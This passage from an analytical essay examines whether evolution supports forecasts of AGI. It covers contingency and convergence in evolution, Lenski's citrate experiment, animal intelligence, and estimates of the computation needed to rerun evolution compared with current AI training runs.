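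### What remains of the premise

The term "non-hard" combines two claims, that the path to human brains is smooth and that evolution completes it on most planets with life. The first could be true without the second. If eukaryotes were a fluke, most planets with life have only bacteria, but nervous systems may still lead fairly reliably to human intelligence wherever they arise, which would be enough for an engineer trying to build it.

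People who accept SIA can keep the premise largely unchanged if they also accept what SIA implies about infinite universes. If they instead reject SIA and follow Carter or Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the claim that most planets with life evolve intelligence is probably false. Intelligence may still have evolved easily once neurons existed, because the dates are compatible with every hard step having come earlier. The abilities of crows and octopuses are relevant evidence here, because humans could have existed even if those abilities had never evolved.

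If Mills and colleagues are right, the whole premise may be true, and an engineer who supplies suitable conditions from the start could skip most of the four billion years. They have shown that this history is possible, but how probable it is depends on biology that nobody yet knows.

Watson's position is less encouraging for AGI than his low count of hard steps suggests. Engineers don't need to reproduce photosynthesis or eukaryotes, but he also considers the combination of traits that separates humans from their close animal relatives unlikely. His reason is that a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years and only one is known. On that view, this last step is the only hard one that engineers can't avoid.

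## Whether the route to intelligence depended on accidents

The dates of evolutionary transitions are evidence of how many were improbable, but they don't show whether life had other ways of reaching the same result. An accident on one route to general intelligence matters little if there are many others, but if there was only one route, evolution succeeded because the accidents on it happened to go the right way. Biologists use the term "contingency" for this dependence on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

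### Gould's replay and Conway Morris's answer

In his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. One of his starting points was the Cambrian sea preserved in the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed that includes many kinds of animal with no living descendants. According to *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*, Gould thought the animals that did survive might have done so because of accidents, such as unpredictable environmental catastrophes, rather than better anatomy, the traditional explanation. He doubted that even in a million replays "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again".

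*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould described the experiment in two ways, with the replay starting either from identical conditions or from conditions that differ in a tiny detail. The paper treats both as tests of path-dependence. A path-dependent process has several possible routes and outcomes, and events along the way change the odds of what comes later. Natural selection pushes populations in a consistent direction, but mutations arise at random, and even a beneficial one can vanish if its first few carriers happen to die.

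Gould's conclusion is about creatures like humans, whereas the evolutionary argument for AGI only needs evolution to produce general intelligence in some form. A replay of evolution that produced generally intelligent descendants of the octopus would support the argument just as well.

Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, repeats his view that evolution would inevitably produce something very like a human. He had written in an earlier book that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs and their bird descendants. A single-celled parasite of marine worms has evolved the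 form of a tapeworm, including attachment structures and segments.

He applies the same reasoning to nervous systems, which only animals have. Sponges have no nerves, but they make many of the proteins that other animals use at the junctions between nerve cells. Plants make acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves use for signalling. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms have independently evolved sodium channels like those in animal nerve cells. Much of the material for a nervous system therefore existed before any animal had one.

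This makes the origin of nerves look less like a fluke. But precursors are easy to recognise in hindsight, and nobody knows how many other lineages had similar parts and never developed nerves. The article also covers mental abilities only up to those of crows, so it offers no evidence about the step from there to a human mind.

Lists of convergent traits generally leave out the cases where a trait could have evolved but did not. Blount, Lenski and Losos give the example of sabre teeth, which evolved at least five times among mammals. No one can say how repeatable the trait is without knowing how often predators in the same circumstances failed to evolve it. A critic can also list animals that evolved only once, such as the platypus, chameleons and elephants. In New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats, the animals included moas, flightless parrots and giant snails, but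 none evolved into close copies of the mammals found elsewhere.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had begun a small version of it in 1988, a year before the book appeared. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, genetically identical except for a neutral marker in half of them. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations, reaching about 500 million cells in the early years. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so any differences between the populations must come from mutation, selection and chance. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which it can later revive.

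After more than 65,000 generations, the twelve populations had changed in many of the same ways. All grew faster than the ancestor and had larger cells, and the same genes had often mutated in several populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. But half evolved much higher mutation rates, and populations that did about equally well on glucose, their usual food, could differ widely on other sugars.

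The largest difference involved citrate. The liquid contains plenty of it, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. One population evolved this ability shortly before generation 31,500, and its numbers later rose several-fold. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how the laboratory nearly missed it. In January 2003 a researcher noticed that the flask was unusually cloudy. Every earlier case had been contamination, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. In April the flask turned cloudy again, and this time tests showed that the bacteria were feeding on citrate.

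The ability might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in this population and made the last step possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by reviving frozen cells from different dates and letting them evolve again. The starting date should make no difference if the first explanation were correct, whereas only the later cells should evolve the ability if the second were.

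Blount and his colleagues replayed evolution thousands of times, starting from 16 points in the population's history. The ability to use citrate reappeared only in populations founded from generation 20,000 or later. Blount reports that 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced no citrate users, and neither did 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. The original population produced only about 2.3 trillion new cells before its first citrate user, assuming its initial daily growth was typical. Since none of the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells succeeded, the ancestor's rate was probably below one in 2.8 trillion (at 95 per cent confidence). That rate alone would not exclude a single very rare mutation, but the success of the later clones shows that history mattered.

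The final mutation copied a stretch of DNA, putting a previously silent gene under the control of a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The gene makes a protein that carries citrate into the cell. The first cells to use citrate grew poorly on it, but further copies of the new arrangement improved their growth.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated the long delay before the bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. It found that this ability would have been slightly useful even to the ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutants that were better at using glucose spread so quickly that a weak citrate user could not compete. The glucose adaptations then made the citrate ability harmful, until later mutations made it slightly useful again. By that time, competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and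 improve.

Conway Morris accepts that the contingency was genuine but considers it "of only parochial relevance". Citrate use was a rare accident in Lenski's twelve isolated flasks, but most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass between them. This is a good reply to the question of whether citrate use evolves somewhere. It is less reassuring to anyone planning to rerun evolution in a closed system, since a computer simulation would resemble Lenski's flasks more than the whole living world.

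The result also depends on what the experiment selected for. Lenski's bacteria mostly competed over glucose, while another research group isolated new citrate users through long, intense selection specifically for that ability. Minnich and Hovde, who worked on a rival citrate experiment, note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that no further cases have appeared in Lenski's populations in about twenty years, but they dispute the usual reading of this as evidence for Gould's view. An engineer can choose the fitness function, so an ability that rarely arises as a by-product of selection for something else may be much easier to obtain by selecting for it directly.

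Genetic engineers had already found a shorter way. Blount describes a 1998 experiment in which putting the citrate gene on a plasmid present in many copies was enough to make a different strain of *E. coli* grow on citrate, without a sequence of preparatory mutations. But the researchers had to know which gene to use, and they could identify it because it already existed in the bacterium.

### How repeatable evolution is in other experiments

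Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, from viruses to multicellular organisms. Populations that started identical and lived in the same conditions usually improved by similar amounts, but their genes and their performance in other conditions varied more. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, likewise argues that some predictability can emerge at higher levels even though individual mutations are unpredictable.

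One of the surveyed experiments tested how well selection can overcome different histories. Researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on maltose instead for 1,000 generations. Fitness on maltose varied widely among the clones at the start, but was similar across the populations by the end. Other experiments found that history had a stronger effect, particularly where the populations had been apart for longer or had adapted to more different environments.

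Comparisons between living species support the same conclusion. Closely related species tend to adapt to similar conditions in similar ways, while distant relatives more often find different solutions. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. An anatomist would call this a failure of convergence, but it also shows an engineer that there are at least two ways to extract grubs.

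The evolutionary argument concerns what a system can do, so similar abilities are more relevant than similar anatomy. But the finding about relatedness limits how well convergence supports the argument. If lineages repeat each other because they inherited the same genes and ways of growing a body, the repetition may depend on an accident in their common ancestor.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

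Some of the animals that Shulman and Bostrom discuss are useful here because they are very distantly related to humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny, worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, use tools and communicate visually.

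The lineage of crows and ravens separated from the human one about 300 million years ago. Without prior training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive other crows to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. According to one review that Shulman and Bostrom cite, elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes.

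Human observers were not bound to find these abilities, any more than they were bound to find sonar in bats. The abilities are strong evidence against a severe barrier between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's, because evolution would have had to overcome it several times on one planet.

How much this supports premise (2′) depends on where else a barrier might be. Shulman lists three interpretations consistent with the animal evidence. The following table adds the one that this evidence rules out and, for illustration, gives all four the same starting probability.

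| Where evolution needed extraordinary luck | Before considering the animals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere after the first nervous systems | 25% | 33% |
| Between the first nervous systems and crow-level abilities | 25% | Near 0% |
| Between crow-level and human-level abilities | 25% | 33% |
| In the common ancestor, whose nervous system was unusually easy to extend | 25% | 33% |

The animal evidence lowers the total probability that luck was needed somewhere from 75 to 67 per cent. It nearly eliminates one possibility but leaves the other three in the same proportions as before. The evidence would change the mind of someone who had thought the early barrier most likely much more, and hardly at all that of someone who had expected the difficulty to lie in language or abstract reasoning.

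### Bird and mammal brains

Similar behaviour could still come from brain circuits that birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor, which would make crows weaker evidence of independent evolution than they seem. Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined this possibility.

Bird brains lack the neat layers of the mammalian neocortex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) reports that this led anatomists a century ago to think that much of bird behaviour was reflexive. Opinion began to change in the 1960s, when the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the brain circuits of pigeons and other birds and compared them with those of mammals. The sensory circuits were equivalent in structure and function, but biologists continued to disagree about whether they had a common origin.

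Rueda-Alaña et al. (2025) compared how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. They studied the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals, and recorded when neurons form, which genes are active in individual cells, and where those cells are. Neurons in equivalent positions in the finished circuits arise at different times and in different regions in the three animals. If the animals had simply inherited the circuits, one would expect them to develop more similarly. The researchers conclude that convergent evolution probably shaped the circuits' components.

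Birds and mammals did not evolve their complex brains entirely separately. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, a press release on both studies, reports that most excitatory neurons, which pass information on through the pallium, evolved in different ways in the different animals. A few types in birds, including some like those of the hippocampus, still resemble mammalian ones and appear to be very old. Developmental differences are also only indirect evidence of separate origins, because evolution can change how an embryo builds an inherited structure.

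Even so, the studies make it less likely that crows are clever only because they inherited a version of the mammalian circuit. They also suggest that the layered neocortex is one of several workable designs, which is encouraging for engineers who don't intend to copy it.

### What the animals can't show

Birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited neurons, and the evolution of neurons may have depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages and differ greatly in construction. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that control their development, because these were present in the common ancestor. Similarly, some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor of birds, mammals and octopuses could have made large brains possible in all its descendants. How much this would matter to engineers depends on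 whether their artificial neurons capture that feature. Models of single neurons predict the behaviour of real ones impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models might still miss something subtle.

Animal intelligence may also fail to scale. A chess program can beat any human player without being a step towards general intelligence, and the way an octopus solves problems might not lead there either. The comparison is weakened by the fact that octopus and crow behaviour seems more general than chess, but nobody has seen either lineage reach human-level intelligence.

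There is no second example of human-level intelligence to settle the question. This is only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans may have kept rivals from emerging, as Mills and colleagues suggest. But that can't explain why no technological species appeared before humans. Watson's point about the last 500 million years therefore still has some force, though the evidence comes from a single planet.

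### Backing up, and getting stuck

Lenski's laboratory threw away its citrate-using bacteria and later restored them from a freezer. In the wild, a lineage that has specialised in the wrong direction can't return to an earlier version and start again. Engineers can keep old designs, restart from any of them, and combine parts from lines of work that developed separately.

Suppose that reaching some result requires five accidents in order, and each happens in one run out of twelve, as citrate use did. If every run has to start from the beginning, one success takes about 12⁵ complete runs on average, or roughly 249,000. If engineers can save each partial success and start the next stage from there, they need about twelve attempts per stage, or 60 in all, because the attempts add across stages instead of multiplying.

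But this works only if the engineers can recognise a partial success. Like their ancestors, the bacteria from generation 20,000 couldn't grow on citrate, and researchers discovered their greater potential only by replaying evolution from them many times. Blount and colleagues describe another replay from Lenski's experiment, which used four early clones from one population, two from a lineage that eventually took over and two from one that died out. The eventual winners were less fit at the time, but in repeated replays they tended to prevail because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations later. A program that always kept the current best scorers might have eliminated them.

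Human research can get stuck in a comparable way. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Neural networks benefited from graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Once chips, programming tools and training are built around one approach, a rival approach has to be tested on equipment that suits it badly, so early results may make it look worse than it is. Similarly, the glucose specialists kept weak citrate users from becoming more common.

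Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that engineers could run into dead ends, but think people are better than evolution at escaping them by changing their approach. That seems right, because researchers can return to an abandoned idea in old publications when better hardware arrives, whereas an extinct lineage is gone. Dead ends are therefore more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it. A delay could still matter, since the argument concludes that AGI will come "before long".

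Path-dependence is a limited objection to the argument from problem difficulty, which requires some route to intelligence that engineers can follow. The human route could have been full of accidents, as long as other routes exist. The animal evidence makes this plausible up to roughly the level of crows and elephants. Beyond that level, humans are the only example, so the argument's supporters need another reason to think that the last step was not a fluke.

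Dependence on accidents is a bigger problem for the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because a rerun of evolution would be path-dependent too. One simulated history might settle on a design that can't be extended, and its operators would then need to run other histories or know how far back to restart. They could avoid most of this extra computation by measuring which candidates have the most potential, but that would require some of the understanding of intelligence that this version of the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

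## What it would cost to repeat evolution on computers

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on premise (3″), that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the selection that produced human intelligence on a human timescale. Two published estimates of the computation required each multiply the amount of nervous tissue alive at one time by the computation needed to imitate it and by the length of the evolutionary history.

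Such totals are counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. A machine running at 1,000 FLOPS for a minute performs 60,000 FLOP.

### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

The fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. In the toy problem with eight-bit strings, scoring a candidate only meant counting ones. To score a candidate brain, a program plausibly has to let it develop, learn and act, and larger brains take more computation to run. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of organisms.

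Shulman and Bostrom started their estimate at the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. This excludes bacteria and similar cells, of which about 5 × 10^30 are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom note one objection, from Eric Baum, who argued that some progress relevant to AI came before neurons, because the way genomes are organised is itself useful to an evolutionary search. If he is right, repeating evolution would take more computation than either estimate.

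A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, though most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If all 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total, which is a deliberately high estimate. Multiplying by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans brings the total to 10^25. Humans add little to this total, since fewer than ten million lived before agriculture, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

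The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how closely the program imitates it. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents that produce a nerve impulse, needs 1.2 million. More detailed models, which divide each neuron into many compartments, need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could need only a hundredth to a thousandth as much as the very simple model.

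| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

In the second row, for example, simulating each neuron takes 1,000 FLOPS, so running 10^25 neurons at their natural speed takes 10^28 FLOPS. Fitting a billion years into one year requires a computer a billion times faster, or 10^37 FLOPS. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the run takes 3 × 10^44 FLOP in total. Running for ten years at a tenth of the speed would take the same total.

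Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end does not. Their least demanding model needs 1 FLOPS per neuron, which gives a total of 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. Applying the thousandfold reduction for group models twice would produce the printed figure, so this may be an arithmetic error. Raising the lower end to 10^34 strengthens their conclusion that the necessary hardware is far out of reach.

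### Cotra's count of worms

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) includes a similar calculation in its forecast of transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her "evolution anchor" is the hypothesis that training such a system would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. It assumes that engineers can do little better than simulate natural selection from a primitive start, such as a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. Cotra doubted that this was the best guide and gave it 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

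She dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the typical animal she chose a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time, and she took the middle value, 10^21. She put each worm's nervous system at 10,000 FLOPS, which is slightly more than one operation per second for each of the 7,500 or so synapses (connections between neurons) in the well-studied species *C. elegans*. The total is

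10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOPS per worm = 10^41 FLOP.

Worms are a reasonable choice for a history of intelligence because, by Cotra's estimate, the world's nematodes together perform about 10^25 operations per second, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 performed by seven billion people at 10^15 each. There were also no people for nearly all of the period, while tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now.

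Cotra's total is about 300 times the total implied by Shulman and Bostrom's printed lower end, but a third of the total implied by the corrected lower end. A *C. elegans* worm has 302 neurons, so her figures imply 3 × 10^23 neurons at about 33 FLOPS each. Shulman and Bostrom assume roughly thirty times as many neurons, mostly because they allow generously for insects. Choosing between worms and insects therefore matters much less than choosing a neuron model, which can change the result by a factor of ten billion.

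The two most computationally demanding neuron models in the table are needed only if a program has to reproduce the electrical activity inside each cell. Cotra estimated how much useful computation a nervous system does. This seems closer to what an evolutionary algorithm needs, because selection acts on behaviour, and a less demanding artificial neuron that led to the same behaviour would work equally well. The less demanding models are therefore more relevant unless some detail of real neurons turns out to be essential.

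### Bodies and surroundings

Both totals cover only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that computing how neurons behave also requires computing the stimuli that reach them. Running the Go program AlphaGo, for example, requires keeping track of the board as well as the network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take a great deal.

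Sempere offered two reference points: the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a £1.2 billion supercomputer designed to simulate the atmosphere but nothing below it, which provides 6 × 10^16. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, used similar figures to calculate total computation. Over a billion years, hardware running Minecraft would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the hardware behind an older global weather simulation about 4 × 10^29, both negligible compared with 10^41.

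But neither of those worlds contains 10^21 worms. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, that many worms would come to two million per square metre. If one Minecraft-class computer simulated the surroundings for every 25 square metres, 50 million worms would share it, and the environment would take about as much computation as their nervous systems, doubling the total. If each worm needed its own computer, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the nervous systems, bringing the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

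Cotra thought that running the model would probably take more computation than running its environment, even in a rich simulated world. She observed that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. That comparison supports her view less well for evolution than for modern AI, because most of the brains in her total are tiny. Minecraft, for example, needs 50 million times as much computation as one of the worm brains.

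Shulman and Bostrom suggested avoiding most of this computation by using an abstract environment. AI programs were already being developed in theorem provers and simple game tournaments, and a well-chosen test might measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for a lifetime. They also doubted that the environment most like nature would be the best one for evolving intelligence. Nature rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight, while engineers could reward abstract reasoning directly.

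Robot experiments give this some support. Researchers have evolved robot controllers in extremely simple simulations based on look-up tables, then transferred them to real machines. One controller let a small wheeled robot perform a memory task. Another distinguished a triangle from a square and steered the robot towards the triangle under very noisy conditions. But these are narrow skills, and the designers knew in advance which features of the world mattered for them. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to evolve lifelike behaviour in machines, have long disagreed about how far the method extends. According to *Simulated Reality*, opponents of simulation argue that virtual agents will evolve more slowly than real time, fail when moved to the real world, or both.

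An abstract environment also weakens the analogy with biological evolution. Evolution on Earth is evidence that selection can produce general intelligence in a world full of predators, prey and rivals, but not that it can do so in a tournament of simple games. Anyone who uses a simpler environment to save computation needs a separate reason to think that success in it requires general intelligence.

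Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this difficulty when they tried to improve on Sempere's figures. They spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve, then gave up. A smaller world would also hold fewer animals, so they would have had to reduce the population. The estimate would then rest on guesses about what might suffice rather than on what evolution used. They also describe a review by Jennifer Lin, who argued that a rerun would need simulated bodies with senses and limbs, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Lin thought simulating the environment could take up a significant fraction of the computation, but did not expect it to be a technological obstacle.

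At the opposite extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. The estimate takes ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider that rate much too low, because atoms interact. Intelligence seems unlikely to depend on the position of every atom, however, so the estimate mostly shows how quickly the required computation grows with detail.

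The forecaster Ege Erdil started instead from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, near the temperature of outer space, this budget would allow 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the figure by a factor of about 10^11, because an arithmetic operation takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the theoretical limit, most of the energy never went into evolution, and the Earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. That leaves 10^36 operations a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

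Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. They regard this as an improved upper bound on how much computation nervous systems did, but note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A program that simulates rain, for example, has to calculate the path that a real raindrop follows without any computation. The Earth's energy budget is therefore not an upper limit on the energy needed to simulate the Earth.

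### If evolution was lucky

All of these totals cover only one successful history. If only a fraction p of histories lead to human-level intelligence, an engineer who repeats the whole process until it works needs 1/p attempts on average. If p is 1 in 1,000, Cotra's 10^41 becomes 10^44. If p is 1 in 10^24, one of the thresholds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered, it becomes 10^65, which is more than the computation needed to simulate every atom once.

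Repeating complete histories is wasteful, however, because a simulated planet can stay habitable for as long as needed. Suppose that success requires six equally hard steps after the first neurons, and that only one planet in 10^20 completes them in the time available. The formula for hard steps then implies that each step would take about 700 times the available time on average. A single simulation that kept going would finish all six in about 4,300 times the available time, so it would need roughly 4 × 10^44 FLOP, compared with 10^61 for repeating complete histories.

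This explains why Erdil could start from odds of about 1 in 10^20, taken from a later model of Hanson's, and still conclude that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude to the anchor. But the increase stays that small only if the difficulty is spread over several steps. If all the difficulty lies in one step, that step takes 10^20 times the available period on average, and running for longer is no better than starting again.

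Luck before the first neurons does not add to either estimate, because both start from the first neurons. Erdil also argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, while the model places the most recent hard step hundreds of millions of years earlier. If so, no correction is needed. But this argument assumes that human intelligence was not itself a hard step, which is the assumption that most needs support.

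### The distance from present training runs

As of July 2026, the largest known training run was that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies may have carried out larger runs without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

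Cotra's total is 2 × 10^14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training runs would take about 20 years to reach it.

| Estimate | Total (FLOP) | Years of growth at 5× a year (range for 6× to 4×) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 | 20 (18–24) |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest model | 3 × 10^41 | 21 (19–25) |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 25 (23–30) |
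| Erdil's energy budget | 10^45 | 26 (24–30) |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 35 (32–41) |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 48 (43–55) |

If the largest training run has kept growing on trend since Grok 4 appeared in 2025, about a year of that time has already passed. Exponential growth also makes the estimates look closer together than they are, because a computation ten billion times larger takes only about 14 more years to reach.

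Shulman and Bostrom were much more pessimistic in 2012. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, provided 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, their corrected lower estimate of 10^34 FLOPS was 120 years away, and their upper estimate almost 190.

The two forecasts extrapolate different trends. Shulman and Bostrom used the improvement of ordinary computers, about 40 per cent a year. The other forecast uses the recent growth of training runs, which includes that kind of improvement but also reflects larger budgets, more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs alone, and expects that the end of this trend could slow total growth after 2027 unless developers add even more chips. They can keep adding chips for a while. Epoch AI reports that the record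 for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Still, none of these sources of growth can continue for 20 years.

### Money and power

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data, reports that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, computation will be about 250 times cheaper in 20 years. With $300 million as a round figure for today's most expensive runs, a run of 10^41 FLOP would then cost about 2 × 10^20 dollars, or roughly two million times the present annual output of the world economy.

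Cotra did not expect growth of this kind to continue. According to Epoch AI's summary of her model, she capped spending on a training run at 1 per cent of the largest national economy's GDP, and expected the price of computation to stop falling once it had dropped by a factor of a million. The spending limit is now about $300 billion, a thousand times the cost of a large run. With hardware a million times cheaper, that would buy a run a billion times larger than Grok 4's, or 5 × 10^35 FLOP. Prices would take about 50 years to fall that far, and the run would still be 200,000 times too small for Cotra's anchor. Economic growth over those decades would raise the spending limit several times over, but the run would still be tens of thousands of times too small.

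Electricity is at least as serious a constraint. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on about 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would consume 7 × 10^28 joules, which Erdil calculates is more than 17,000 times the Earth's annual energy budget. The Sun emits that much energy in about three minutes, so the computation is physically possible, but it is far beyond a civilisation limited to the energy available on one planet.

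Better chips would greatly reduce the energy needed, but only up to a point. If each operation erases 100 to 1,000 bits, as in Erdil's conversion, a computer at room temperature working at Landauer's limit would still need between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 joules, or 50 to 500 years of humanity's present energy use. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory need less, but no one has built a large computer that works this way.

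### What the estimates bound

The evolution anchor is best suited to setting a rough upper bound on the computation AGI will need, and neither estimate is a prediction of the actual amount. If evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 operations, a search at least as efficient should not need many more. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, defended her method as a way to set bounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

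But 10^41 operations is an upper bound only if evolution succeeded without much luck after the first neurons appeared, and if a rerun can use an environment that takes little more computation to simulate than the brains in it. If either condition fails, even this crude method could take many orders of magnitude more computation. The figure is also not a lower bound, because the calculation doesn't rule out a different method that needs far less, so someone can think AGI is close without believing that anyone will ever perform 10^41 operations.

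The computing requirements are a bigger problem for premise (3″), because the argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on repeating evolution on computers. Even if it is enough to simulate one planet with an environment that takes little computation, spending 1 per cent of a superpower's economy after 50 years of falling prices would still leave computing power short by a factor of 200,000 on Cotra's estimate and about 6 × 10^15 on the most detailed neuron model. Better search methods would therefore have to reduce the computation needed by between five and sixteen orders of magnitude.

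## How efficient selection is, and what engineering can save

Better search methods would have to save five to sixteen orders of magnitude, which is a lot, but natural selection is a very wasteful way to look for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons. Much selection concerns traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the competition between immune systems and parasites. Selection can work against cleverer animals because they may need more energy or take longer to mature, and where animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Selection also doesn't use the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. Engineers could also get past some of evolution's dead ends by setting a series of progressively harder tests.

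Shulman and Bostrom wrote only that the savings from avoiding all this "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Five orders of magnitude would roughly close the gap that remains on Cotra's estimate after 50 years of falling prices. Twenty-five would reduce her 10^41 operations to 10^16, which a laptop could perform in a few hours. A range this wide can't support premise (3″), but it keeps the premise from being refuted.

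Some of these wastes probably matter less than they seem. Many lethal mutations kill an embryo before it has a working nervous system, and the estimates of evolution's computation count only nervous systems. Avoiding those mutations would therefore barely reduce the total.

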